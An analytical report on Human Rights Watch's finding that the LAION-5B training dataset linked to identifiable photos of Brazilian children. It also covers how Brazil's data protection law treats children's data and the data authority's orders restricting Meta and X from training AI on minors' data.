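# Hye Jung Han's calls for Brazilian law protecting children's data from AI training

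## What did Han find, and what did Brazilian law already say about children's data?

Hye Jung Han is a senior researcher and advocate on children's rights and technology at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses. According to her staff biography, *Hye Jung Han*, she previously worked at UNICEF, advising its teams on the ethical use of data and technology in aid for children. In June 2024 she reported that LAION-5B, a dataset used to train AI image generators, contained links to identifiable photos of Brazilian children.

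In the same report, Human Rights Watch called for a planned national policy on children's digital rights to ban scraping children's personal data (copying it automatically from websites) into AI systems. It also wanted the policy to ban making digital replicas of children, meaning AI-made or AI-altered likenesses, without consent. Brazil already had a data protection law with an article on minors. Whether that law forbade what Han had found depends largely on how one reads a single paragraph of it.

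### How a family photo ends up in training data

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. LAION, a German nonprofit, released 5.85 billion such pairs as LAION-5B. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe searching the code of web pages in Common Crawl for images with "alt-text", a short description that browsers show when a picture doesn't load and screen readers read to blind users. Common Crawl is a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008. It publishes a snapshot about once a month, and a recent one holds around 3 billion pages.

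Their software then downloaded the pictures and threw out any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture. Pairs with English text had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. This last step removed about 90 percent of the initial 50 billion images.

The published dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves. Each entry gives an image's web address, its text, its dimensions, the CLIP score and some automatic ratings, such as how likely the image is to be pornographic. Anyone training on LAION-5B downloads the images from these addresses, as the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did with several subsets.

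So suppose a parent puts a birthday photo on a blog that only relatives read. If a crawler can open the page and the photo has a caption, the photo qualifies. The size of the audience plays no part, and no step that Schuhmann and colleagues describe takes out ordinary pictures of children. An accurate caption even improves the photo's chances, since CLIP keeps the pairs whose text fits. The parent can delete the photo later, which breaks the link but does nothing about copies that developers have already downloaded. (Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use the dataset only for academic research, but a recommendation was all it was.)

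### The June 2024 findings

Human Rights Watch found 170 photos of children from at least ten states, including Ceará in the north-east and Rio Grande do Sul in the far south. They show newborns in doctors' hands, small children dancing in their underwear at home and teenagers at a high school carnival. One shows a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. Its caption and embedded information give both girls' names and the identity and exact location of the Santa Catarina hospital where the baby was born. Other children's names appeared in the caption or web address of the image. LAION-5B stores captions and web addresses, so it can hold personal data even though it only links to the images.

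Many of these photos had been seen by few people, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. In *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials*, Roytburg (2024) reported for Fortune magazine that Han traced many of them to parenting blogs and to family YouTube videos with few views. The oldest dated from 1994. LAION confirmed that its dataset contained the photos. In a September follow-up, *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), Human Rights Watch counted 358 Brazilian children in the images it had found.

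Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, which is fewer than 5,850. More than 2.9 percent of the entries Han reviewed were photos of Brazilian children.

That share does not apply to the whole dataset, because Han's entries were evidently not a random sample. She must have searched where she expected to find children. Scaling the share up would give at least 170 million photos of Brazilian children, which cannot be right. Portuguese is not among the five most common languages in the multilingual part of LAION-5B. The fifth, Chinese, accounts for 6.3 percent of that part's 2.26 billion entries, so fewer than about 142 million entries have Portuguese captions, on any subject. Some Brazilian photos will have English captions, or captions too short to classify, but hardly enough to make the 170 million figure plausible.

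It is unclear how Han searched the dataset. The June report describes no method, and she told Fortune only why she looked. Sexual deepfakes of Brazilian schoolgirls had struck her as so realistic that she went looking for the cause, which led her to the training data. LAION offered a public tool for searching the dataset by text or example image. Such a search would explain the high share of hits, but neither source mentions one. Outsiders could not easily repeat the work in June 2024, because LAION had withdrawn the public versions of the dataset the previous December, after Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in it.

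The 170 photos are therefore a minimum. They show that LAION-5B includes photos of identifiable Brazilian children. The true number is very probably higher, because nearly all of the dataset is unexamined, but the 170 photos cannot be used to estimate it. Han also told ABC News (2024), the Australian broadcaster, that children seemed over-represented in "the sample that I looked at", but a hand-picked sample cannot show whether they are over-represented in the whole dataset.

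Human Rights Watch did not report which parts of LAION-5B held the 170 links. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on the English-language part and two smaller selections of high-resolution and attractive images, so a given photo with a Portuguese caption may or may not have been included. Human Rights Watch pointed out that Han could do this research only because LAION-5B is open, so her findings do not show what is in AI companies' private datasets.

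The deepfakes that prompted Han's investigation are a separate body of evidence. At least 85 girls in Alagoas, Minas Gerais, Pernambuco, Rio de Janeiro, Rio Grande do Sul and São Paulo reported that classmates had used AI tools to make sexually explicit fakes of them from photos on their social media profiles, and had shared the fakes online. Human Rights Watch did not trace the fakes to LAION-5B or name the tools involved. It argued more generally that training on photos of Brazilian children makes models better at producing realistic images of such children. Han went further, telling Roytburg that the photos she found "absolutely contributed" to that ability. Children's photos as a whole may well have contributed, but nobody has shown that the 170 she found did.

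### The law in force

Brazil's General Personal Data Protection Law (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018) covers information about any identified or identifiable person, including a photo captioned with a child's name. It also applies to companies abroad if the person was in Brazil when the company collected the data.

Under Article 7 of the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), anyone who processes personal data needs one of ten legal grounds. Most cover matters such as contracts, lawsuits, medical care and credit, which have little to do with scraping. The ground for research bodies applies only to those set up under Brazilian law and based in Brazil, which excludes LAION. A developer of image generators could realistically rely only on consent, which is hard to collect from millions of strangers, or on legitimate interest, which allows a developer to use data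 without consent if it has a lawful need that the person's rights do not outweigh. To rely on legitimate interest, Article 10 requires the developer to have a concrete purpose, use only strictly necessary data, be open about the use, and respect what the person could legitimately expect.

The fact that the photos were already online is a weak defense for the developer, because anyone reusing publicly accessible data must still consider the purpose for which it was made public. The law waives consent for data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, but a family photo contains the child's data and is usually posted by a parent. Exclusively academic work is exempt from most of the law, though it still needs a legal ground. LAION might try to invoke this exemption, but a company training a commercial product could not.

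Article 14 adds protection for minors. Its opening sentence requires that any processing of children's and adolescents' data be in their best interests. For children, paragraph 1 also requires specific and highlighted consent from at least one parent or guardian. Paragraph 3 allows exceptions only for contacting the parents or protecting the child, and even then nobody may pass the data to third parties without consent. Paragraph 1 mentions only *crianças*, who in Brazilian law are under 12. Fernandes (2020), in *Tratamento de dados de adolescentes no Brasil e a necessária proteção*, reads the article as allowing adolescents to consent without their parents.

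### Two readings of Article 14

Human Rights Watch reads paragraph 1 literally. In *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI*, from December 2024, it wrote that anyone processing children's data must both act in the child's best interests and have specific consent from a parent or guardian. Han had told Fortune much the same in June. For children under 12, this reading is close to the text, leaving aside the exceptions in paragraph 3. The congressional committee that reported on the original bill also understood the article this way. The reading goes too far for teenagers, because Human Rights Watch calls everyone under 18 a child and the paragraph on parental consent does not.

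The ANPD, the national data protection authority that enforces the LGPD, reads the article differently. In its Statement 1 of May 2023, it decided that minors' data can be used on any ground in Article 7 or, for sensitive data such as health records, any ground in Article 11's shorter list, provided that the minor's best interests prevail in the specific case. *Voto nº 12/2023/DIR/AS/ANPD* (Sabbat, 2023), a vote by one of the ANPD's directors that the other four followed, contains the reasoning. On this view, paragraph 1 only governs how to obtain consent when consent is the chosen ground.

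Arthur Pereira Sabbat argues against requiring consent every time, mainly because parents may refuse it against the child's interests. If a school needed consent to process a pupil's data before it could enrol the pupil, a parent could keep the child out of school by refusing. He adds that constant requests wear parents out, and that consent gives them an illusion of control when they know far less than the company asking.

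The school example is a good argument against making consent the only ground, but a much weaker one for allowing legitimate interest. In the ANPD's consultation, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2022) and a commission of the São Paulo bar argued for a middle option, which was to treat minors' data like sensitive data and allow only the grounds in Article 11. Those grounds include legal obligations, public policy and health care, so schools and hospitals could still use the data, but they do not include legitimate interest. Sabbat rejected this option because the law defines sensitive data by type of information, not type of person, and because ruling grounds out in advance might block some uses that benefit children. He gave no example of such a use, and he did not explain in his vote why Congress would have written the narrow exceptions in paragraph 3 if every other ground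 was available anyway.

Still, the ANPD did not mean its reading as a "blank cheque", a phrase Sabbat quotes from the authority's technical staff. Sabbat had the word "prevailing" added to the statement so that the child's best interests would override the other interests at stake, not just count among them. *Hipóteses legais de tratamento de dados pessoais* (Teófilo, Costa and colleagues, 2024), the ANPD's guide to legitimate interest, says a company must record what it took the child's best interests to be, how it weighed them against its own, and why the risks are not excessive. If the result is inconclusive, the company must find another legal ground.

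Teófilo and colleagues generally consider legitimate interest more suitable where the company already has a direct relationship with the child and the processing protects or benefits that child. In other cases, they ask for extra caution and a search for less invasive alternatives. In one of the guide's examples, a school can probably log pupils' use of its wi-fi on this ground, because it knows the pupils and is protecting them. In another, the maker of a geography app cannot rely on it to show children advertisements for sugary food.

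Statement 1 binds only the ANPD itself, so a court could take the stricter view. Sabbat wanted a proper regulation to follow, and the authority opened a call for input on one in June 2024, the month of Han's report (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024). The topic later left the regulatory agenda. In *Proteção de Dados de Crianças e Adolescentes*, a 2026 report for the ANPD's advisory council, Boava, Bialer and colleagues attribute this to the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that extends Brazil's child protection statute to online services. They explain that the ANPD now deals with children's data across all its work. When the authority acted against Meta in July 2024, it had only the statement and the guide to rely on, because there was no dedicated rule.

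For the two-year-old in Santa Catarina, the two readings differ mostly in procedure. If Human Rights Watch is right, using her photo without parental consent was already unlawful. If the ANPD is right, a developer could claim legitimate interest but would have to weigh that interest against hers. The developer seems unlikely to pass that test, since it has no relationship with her and training an image generator does not benefit her, but someone would first have to make it carry out the test. The teenagers at the carnival are in a weaker position because Paragraph 1 does not cover them. Even on a strict reading, a developer needs a legal ground and must act in their best interests, but does not need a parent's consent.

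## What did Han and Human Rights Watch ask Brazil to do, and how strong is the case?

Human Rights Watch set out its requests in June 2024 and revised them that September. It kept the two proposed bans much the same, but moved them from one planned document to others.

### The requests and the UN's response

In April 2024 CONANDA, the national council that sets policy on children's rights, published Resolution 245. It gave the council and the Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship 90 days to develop a national policy on children's rights in the digital environment. In its June report, Human Rights Watch asked that this policy prohibit scraping children's personal data into AI systems and "the nonconsensual digital replication or manipulation of children's likenesses". It also asked that the policy give children who suffer harm a way to seek justice and remedy. It made a much more general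 request to Congress, asking that the proposed AI rules include data privacy protections for everyone, especially children.

The national policy was a natural place for the bans because it was due within weeks and the resolution already restricted the use of children's data. In official slides on the Chamber of Deputies website, Meireles summarises the resolution's data rules as minimal collection, informed consent from guardians, no commercial use and protection against abusive surveillance. A scraping ban would go further than the rule on commercial use, because it would also cover a nonprofit such as LAION. But a policy is a weak way to prohibit anything, because under Brazil's constitution only a law can oblige people to do something or refrain from it. A developer could therefore have argued that the policy did not bind it.

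By September the policy was late, as Human Rights Watch noted in a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which reviews how countries apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Human Rights Watch still wanted the policy to protect children's data in general terms, but it now asked the Committee to press the Brazilian government to put both bans and the remedy into the proposed AI rules and the national AI plan. It did not explain the change, though it pointed out that the plan, a four-year programme worth 23 billion reais, did not mention protecting human rights or children's rights.

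The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2025) took up much of this in its *Concluding observations on the combined fifth to seventh periodic reports of Brazil*, adopted on 30 May 2025. It told Brazil to strengthen data protection for children, implement Resolution 245 and adopt the national policy without delay. It also called for "a clear prohibition on using children's data in AI systems", in the words of the UN's press release in Scoop's *UN Child Rights Committee Publishes Findings On Brazil, Indonesia, Iraq, Norway, Qatar* (2025), and for ways to hold violators accountable and provide remedy.

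That is broader than the scraping ban Human Rights Watch had proposed. Read literally, it covers a reading app that adapts to a pupil's mistakes, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. The Committee asked for less on replicas. It urged Brazil to speed up Bill 5342/2023, on AI-generated pornography, but did not recommend a general ban on replicas of children.

The Committee's recommendations do not bind Brazil, and it is hard to say how much Human Rights Watch influenced them. Others also briefed the Committee, including Alana Institute (2024), a children's rights organisation based in Brazil, which sent a report covering the digital environment in March 2024 and an update that summer. Alana Institute (2025) later listed the rapid development of AI among the challenges Brazil faced in protecting children online.

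### One photo, two bans

Suppose again that a parent puts a child's birthday photo on a family blog. The scraping ban would apply if someone's software copied the photo, or a caption naming the child, into training data, even if nobody ever made a fake from the photo. The replica ban would apply if someone made a fake picture or video of the child without consent, even if the fake wasn't sexual and the photo had never been in a dataset.

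The scraping ban and the replica ban cannot replace each other. The classmates who made sexual fakes of Brazilian girls used photos from the girls' social media profiles. If they saved the photos by hand and uploaded them to an app, they were not scraping in any ordinary sense, so only the replica ban would cover what they did. But a replica ban would not cover the dataset entry that gave a two-year-old's name and the hospital where her sister was born.

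Human Rights Watch made consent an exception to only one of the bans. A family could agree to a replica, although neither document says whether the parent, the child or both would have to agree. The scraping ban has no such exception. (The September submission blurs this slightly, because it also suggests that the Committee ask Brazil how it will prevent "nonconsensual" scraping.)

### Why go beyond sexual deepfakes?

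Brazilian lawmakers had already proposed bills against sexual AI images made without consent. Human Rights Watch called these efforts urgent and important but said they tackled only "one symptom" of a deeper problem, the lack of protection for most of children's data. Han told Roytburg something similar about American state laws. She wanted lawmakers to keep children's data out of AI systems completely, a "futureproof" measure because they would not have to predict each new way of misusing it.

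This argument is more convincing about privacy than about deepfakes. According to Human Rights Watch, AI tools can clone a child from a handful of photos or even one. If so, a classmate who wants to make a deepfake of a girl needs only a picture of her and a capable model, which may have learned what people look like from adults and from children in other countries. It is unclear how much less realistic the fakes would be if the training data had included no Brazilian children, and Human Rights Watch gives no evidence on this. The replica ban deals with fakes much more directly.

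The scraping ban has a firmer basis in the argument about consent. Human Rights Watch said in its submission that the way AI is developed and used does not allow children and their guardians to consent meaningfully. A parent who lets a school put a class photo on its website has a fair idea of who will look at it, but neither the parent nor the company training an image generator can know what people will make with the generator in five years' time. Some of the families in Han's findings had posted their photos up to a decade before LAION-5B existed, so they could not have considered the question.

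Changing one's mind is difficult too. A school can take a photo down, but Human Rights Watch says that models trained on the earlier dataset "cannot forget" the images LAION later removed. This is slightly overstated, because a developer could train a new model without the photo, but a developer is very unlikely to do so at one family's request.

The consent argument applies more strongly to some uses of children's photos than to others. A hospital that wants pictures to train a tool for diagnosing a childhood skin disease can tell parents fairly precisely how it will use the photos. The scraping ban would still allow this, because the hospital would get the photos from families instead of copying them from the web. The ban therefore partly addresses Sabbat's worry about blocking uses that benefit children, but the Committee's broader wording does not.

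### Should families take their photos offline?

LAION told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for removing personal photos from the internet, and that this was the most effective protection against misuse. The claim about effectiveness has some merit, because deleting a photo breaks the link for later users of the dataset, while removing only the link leaves the photo online for other crawlers to find.

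But parents would have to know they had a reason to delete the photo, and delete it before anyone copied it. Being careful from the start may not be enough either. According to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Being Trained on Protected Photos of Children*, Human Rights Watch's later research on Australian children found photos taken from unlisted YouTube videos, which do not appear in search results.

In reply, Han told Roytburg that "the burden of responsibility should not be placed on children and parents" when they cannot guard against the technology. She had asked LAION to keep children's data out in future and to remove it regularly from the existing dataset, but said it had committed to neither.

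### Do models reproduce the photos they learn from?

LAION also disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Human Rights Watch had said that these models can produce identical copies of their training material, and its UN submission cites Carlini and colleagues (2023), *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

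Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and looked for outputs that nearly matched the original. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that they found 94 such images with a strict automatic similarity test and 109 when people compared the pictures by eye.

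So LAION's denial was wrong, because Stable Diffusion had learned from LAION's data and reproduced some of it. But Carlini and colleagues recovered only 94 of the 350,000 images they tried, about one in 3,700, and they had chosen those images for how often they were repeated. A birthday photo on one little-read blog is a very different case. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered none. But Google's Imagen model reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its own training data, each of which appeared there only once.

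Copying of whole images seems to have become less common since. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), citing Webster (2023), says that verbatim memorisation is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. It therefore tests for verbatim copies only in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In version 2.0, which was trained on a deduplicated part of LAION-5B, it tests only for "template" copies, which keep most of a training image but vary some details.

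Other findings are less reassuring. Duplication does not explain all copying, and *Cyclic Denoising* describes research in which the text given to the model mattered about as much. A caption with a child's full name might conceivably help to trigger a copy, though nobody has shown this for the photos Han found. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that "local" memorisation, where a model copies only part of an image, is harder to detect and prevent than copying of the whole. A model that reproduced only a child's face from a photo would be copying in this way. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a valid extraction test finds only material that a model has memorised but can miss some of it, so these counts are minimums.

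An image generator is therefore unlikely to reproduce any particular family photo, and Human Rights Watch makes that risk sound greater than the evidence suggests when it describes models as "notorious" for leaking private information. But the case for a scraping ban does not depend on that risk, because anyone with a copy of LAION-5B could read the children's names in it without using a model.

### What LAION removed

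LAION acted on Han's findings. On 1 June 2024 it promised to remove the photos, but by 16 August it had not told Human Rights Watch that it had done so. Two weeks later it released a revised dataset. LAION (2024) says in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that Han sent it 399 links in two reports. It found private information behind only some of them but removed every match as a precaution. It does not say how many it confirmed or what it counted as private. Some of Han's links may have been mistakes, or LAION may not have counted photos that showed a child's face without a name. Human Rights Watch checked the new dataset and confirmed that the photos were gone.

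Human Rights Watch took this as proof that children's data can be removed from training datasets. That is true of photos somebody has already found, but the revised dataset still has about 5.5 billion entries, and Han looked at only a tiny fraction of them.

Old copies of the dataset are another problem. LAION urged research groups to switch to the new version or delete from their copies whatever the new version leaves out. This would remove the photos Han reported only from the copies of groups that chose to do it, and it would not change models already trained on the old dataset.

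### Finding children in billions of images

A scraping ban would require developers to find photos of children that nobody has reported, which is difficult. When LAION searched for images of sexual abuse, it used about 16 million hashes (digital fingerprints of known images) from child protection organisations, along with others from Stanford researchers. It found 2,236 matching links without opening any pictures. No such list exists for ordinary photos of children, such as birthday photos, and compiling one would require collecting the photos.

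Developers would have to use software to guess whether a picture shows a child. LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse images out of a dataset of this size, and a filter would surely have difficulty distinguishing a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Even a filter that caught 99 percent of the images showing children would miss about 585,000 if such images made up 1 percent of LAION-5B (a made-up figure).

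A law could nevertheless require a serious effort, and a dataset can remain useful even if developers remove too much. To get rid of most sexual content, LAION left about 176 million images, around 3 percent of the total, out of the stricter version of its new dataset, and it still offers that version as a reference dataset for research. A developer could similarly skip family blogs and school websites altogether. Human Rights Watch did not say whether a developer would break the ban by missing a single photo or only by failing to look for such photos, and the difference matters a good deal.

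It is also unclear who would be responsible, because Common Crawl, LAION and the developer each handle the data in turn. According to Roytburg, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told the Associated Press that filtering was LAION's job. LAION stresses that it has never distributed the images themselves. A ban on scraping data "into AI systems" might cover all three, but a general web archive like Common Crawl could reasonably argue that it is not building an AI system.

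Brazil's data protection law applies to organisations abroad, but Brazil has little practical power over LAION, a volunteer nonprofit in Germany. When LAION withdrew its dataset in December 2023, it had consulted Hamburg's regulator and cited EU law, as LAION (2023) explains in *Safety Review for LAION 5B*. A Brazilian ban would probably work mainly against companies with users and revenue in Brazil, which have much more to lose, regardless of who scraped the data for them.

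### Would the bans add anything to Article 14?

Han's June report said Brazil's data protection law did not protect children enough, but she and Human Rights Watch also read the law as requiring a guardian's consent. If the law already forbids what LAION did, it is fair to ask why Brazil needs a new ban.

The two statements are compatible. Even on Human Rights Watch's reading of Article 14, a developer may use a young child's photo if a parent agrees, and Human Rights Watch doubts that such agreement can mean much. On the data authority's reading, the developer might not need to ask, and the family might never find out that it used the photo. A scraping ban would remove both possibilities and would also cover teenagers. For young children, the ban would mainly add certainty, because a developer would probably fail the authority's balancing test anyway.

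The replica ban would change more. The data protection law exempts individuals who use data for purely private, non-commercial purposes, so it may not apply to a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home. The constitution entitles people to compensation when someone violates their right to their own image, but a family has to sue for it after the damage is done. A law against sexual deepfakes would not help a girl whose classmates had made a convincing fake video of her insulting a teacher.

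## How closely did the data authority's orders against Meta and X match the requests?

Human Rights Watch did not ask the ANPD for anything in its June 2024 report, but about three weeks later the authority ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. In December 2024 it ordered the social network X to stop training on children's data. For the data they cover, the orders are about as strict as the scraping ban Human Rights Watch wanted. But each order binds only one company, and neither would have prevented LAION-5B from including the photos Han found.

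### Why the ANPD stopped Meta

In May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so that, from 26 June, it could train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and captions. In the European Union, Meta announced the change by email and in its apps, then paused it in mid-June after Ireland's regulator objected. Brazilians got no such message and had to find out from the privacy policy, a post on Meta's Brazilian blog or the news.

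On 2 July the ANPD announced a preventive measure, a provisional order meant to prevent harm while an investigation continues. *A ANPD e a Governança em Rede* (Tonin, Cella and Stafforti, 2024) explains that Brazilian law allows an authority to issue one without first hearing the company if the risk is imminent. The order also protected people who did not use Meta's services but might appear in, for instance, a friend's photo. If Meta did not show within five working days that it had complied, it would owe 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day, or about 18 million reais over a full year, which is a small sum for Meta.

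The ANPD's board adopted director Miriam Wimmer's reasoning in Vote 11/2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the board found four potential violations of the LGPD.

Meta claimed a legitimate interest in using the posts. The ANPD objected that photos, videos and text can reveal a person's politics, religion or sex life, and that the LGPD does not allow such sensitive data to be processed on this ground. Even for other data, Meta had to respect what people could legitimately expect. They had posted mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, often long before the policy changed, and could not have foreseen that Meta would train AI on their posts.

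The ANPD also found that Meta had not told Brazilians clearly what it was doing and had made it too hard for them to refuse. *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, by Lima and Augustini, lists the eight steps an Instagram user had to take to object: open a menu, scroll to "About", choose the privacy policy, open a second menu, choose "Other policies and articles", find the page on generative AI, click on the right to object, and fill in a form giving reasons. Europeans could reach their form in three clicks from a link that Meta sent them. The ANPD had already told Meta in 2021, when it reviewed WhatsApp's privacy policy, to make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

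The fourth ground was children's data. To rely on legitimate interest, Meta needed to have documented the balancing test described in the ANPD's guide, weighing children's best interests against its own. The ANPD pointed out that Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children and contained no measures to reduce the risks to them. It found the poor notice and awkward opt-out especially alarming because they also affected minors.

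Lima and Augustini instead write that, according to this part of the vote, Meta also failed to show it had obtained specific consent from a parent or guardian, which would bring the ANPD close to Human Rights Watch's reading of Article 14. Future of Privacy Forum's account is more plausible because it fits the ANPD's May 2023 statement, which allows legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing minors' data. A balancing test would also be pointless if Meta needed parental consent anyway. The ANPD therefore seems to have stopped Meta without adopting Human Rights Watch's stricter reading.

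### Meta's objection

Meta insisted that it complied with Brazilian law. In Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024), a spokesperson called the order "a step backwards for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Meta had said almost the same about Europe a few weeks earlier. For adults' data, the delay lasted about three months, including a notice period.

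Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, made a better objection. He told the Associated Press that the ANPD had punished Meta, the only big technology company to say clearly and in advance that it would train AI on its users' data. He said other companies would "very likely" disclose less as a result.

Openness can make a company's AI training easier to stop, because a regulator can only act on training it knows about, and Han could examine LAION-5B only because it was open. But Meta had been much less open with Brazilians than with Europeans, which was one of the ANPD's complaints. X opted all its users into AI training without telling them, but a user noticed in July 2024 and the ANPD began investigating that month.

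### How Meta regained access to adults' data

Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least give it more time. On 10 July the board refused to lift it, following Vote 19/2024 by another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had described measures it intended to take, but had given no date for them and no evidence that they were in effect. But the board accepted that Meta could not confirm a complete halt by the original deadline, and gave it five more working days.

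Meta then submitted a compliance plan, and on 30 August the ANPD let it resume training on adults' data. According to Future of Privacy Forum, Meta agreed to:

- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before it began
- give users and non-users a direct link to an opt-out form that took fewer clicks
- explain the training more clearly in its privacy policy and in banners
- pseudonymise data before training, which means replacing names and other identifiers, and guard against attempts to work out who the data came from.

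This plan dealt with the complaints about notice and opting out. It did much less to address the objection that legitimate interest cannot justify using sensitive data, since an email from Meta does not make a photo of someone at a church or a political rally any less revealing. The ANPD left that question to the main investigation.

The data authority kept the ban on Meta using data from people under 18. Better notices and an easier form could not resolve that issue, because Meta had still not shown that it had properly balanced its interest against children's. The part of the Meta decision that lasted was therefore the closest to Han's concerns, though most of the original order was about other issues.

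### Did Human Rights Watch influence the order?

Human Rights Watch said in *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI*, published the day after the order, that two of the ANPD's arguments "reflected" its recommendations. One was the importance of protecting children's data from scraping and misuse by AI systems. The other was that companies should respect the purpose for which people had shared their data, sometimes years or decades before the AI systems existed. Human Rights Watch did not claim to have caused the suspension. Han told the Associated Press that the decision would help protect children from worrying that data they had shared with friends and family might be used to harm them.

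The ANPD's arguments overlap with Han's, but the ANPD had its own sources for them. The LGPD already required companies to respect people's legitimate expectations and children's best interests. The ANPD had explained both requirements in its February 2024 guide to legitimate interest, four months before Han's report, and it cited that guide in the Meta decision.

There is much better evidence that Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, influenced the order. On 26 June, the day the policy took effect, Idec sent a complaint, *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial (IA)* (2024), to the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority. Idec asked for an immediate suspension of the new policy and a bar on training without prior consent. The complaint made three of the ANPD's four points at length and the point about children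 more briefly. The ANPD announced its order six days after the complaint.

Future of Privacy Forum describes the investigation as one that the ANPD opened on its own initiative, whereas Idec says that its complaint led to the order. Both may be right, since an authority can open its own case after someone alerts it to a problem. A technical note by the ANPD (2025) confirms that it received the complaint. The note also mentions that its inspectors asked the agency's lawyers whether a complainant could take part in an investigation that arose from its own complaint. (The note dates the complaint to 26 July, which must be a slip, because the suspension was already in force by then.)

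Idec acknowledged in its letter that the ANPD had already told Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking outlet, on 19 June that it would question Meta about its failure to inform Brazilian users. Idec probably made the planned inquiry broader and more urgent, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

The one documented link between Han's findings and the Meta case is a footnote in Idec's letter, where Idec cites Human Rights Watch's June report as an example of AI training on children's data. The ANPD had this reference to Han's work before it acted, but the footnote supports a single sentence in a letter of more than 60 paragraphs. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor Lima and Augustini mention Human Rights Watch in their detailed accounts of the decision, and Lima and Augustini credit Idec with prompting it. Han's report may have made the ANPD take the children's argument more seriously,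 but nobody has established that it did.

### The order against X

X's case began with Grok, the chatbot developed by another of Elon Musk's companies. After European regulators filed complaints, X suspended its use of Europeans' data to train Grok, but not its use of Brazilians' data. In October 2024 it announced a new privacy policy, effective 15 November, that would also let third parties train AI on its users' data. The ANPD told Agência Brasil (2024), the state news agency, that it might take further measures if it found a risk of significant harm.

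On 16 December, the data authority barred X from training generative AI on the data of users under 18 and from sharing their data with third parties for that purpose. MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024) reports that X also had to disable the data-sharing options for these users, state the restriction in its privacy policy or help pages, and clarify whether its privacy impact assessments applied to Brazil. X had five working days to do this, and ten to remove wording that would let it collect and use Brazilians' data for unspecified purposes.

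Unlike the first Meta order, the order against X did not suspend training on adults' data. The ANPD began with the position it had taken two months to reach with Meta.

In a compliance plan for Brazil's 2026 elections, X (2026) describes Grok as the work of SpaceXAI, a separate company responsible for training it. The bar on sharing is therefore important, because if the order had covered only X's own training, X could have passed the posts to SpaceXAI to train on.

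Human Rights Watch welcomed the order as the latest in "a series of powerful moves" and urged other governments to follow Brazil. It also warned about the scraping of children's data into AI systems, although X did not need to scrape anything because users had posted the data on its own platform.

### How far the orders go

The orders are closer to the scraping ban than to Article 14 in two respects. They cover everyone under 18, whereas the article's paragraph on parental consent covers only children under 12. None of the published accounts mentions an exception for families who agree to the training either, so the restrictions do not depend on a parent understanding what AI companies might do with a photo.

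The orders are otherwise far narrower than the requests. Human Rights Watch wanted a rule for everyone who scrapes children's data, but the ANPD's orders apply only to the companies they name, not to LAION, Common Crawl or other AI developers.

The orders also do not address digital replicas, because they restrict only what goes into a model. Human Rights Watch had asked for a way to seek justice and remedy, but the known terms include nothing for children whose data a company has already used.

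Even for Meta, it is unclear which photos the order protects. Future of Privacy Forum describes the exception as covering data from individuals under 18, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, describes Meta's commitment as not using data from the *accounts* of minors. If a mother posts a photo of her five-year-old publicly on Instagram, Meta may not train on it under the first description, because it shows a child. Under the second, Meta may use the photo unless she opts out, because the account belongs to an adult.

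A rule covering only minors' accounts would do little for the youngest children. Facebook and Instagram require users to be at least 13, so most photos of babies and small children are on adults' accounts. Lima and Augustini discuss "sharenting", in which parents post about their children, as a particular risk in Brazil. Many of the photos Han found came from parents' blogs and family videos, and the rule would not cover the same kind of material on Meta's platforms.

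It is also unclear whether the bar covers photos from outside those platforms. According to a Meta help page quoted by Idec, the company also trains on public information from the internet, such as open blog posts. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ANPD did not address whether it mattered where Meta had obtained the data. The bar might stop Meta from scraping a child's photo from a blog if it covers all data about under-18s, but it does not if it covers only minors' accounts.

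According to Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD's decisions also leave open whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before July 2024 and what would become of any data it had used, including children's. The new policy was in force for less than a week before the suspension, but Idec argued from the policy's wording that Meta was already training on the posts.

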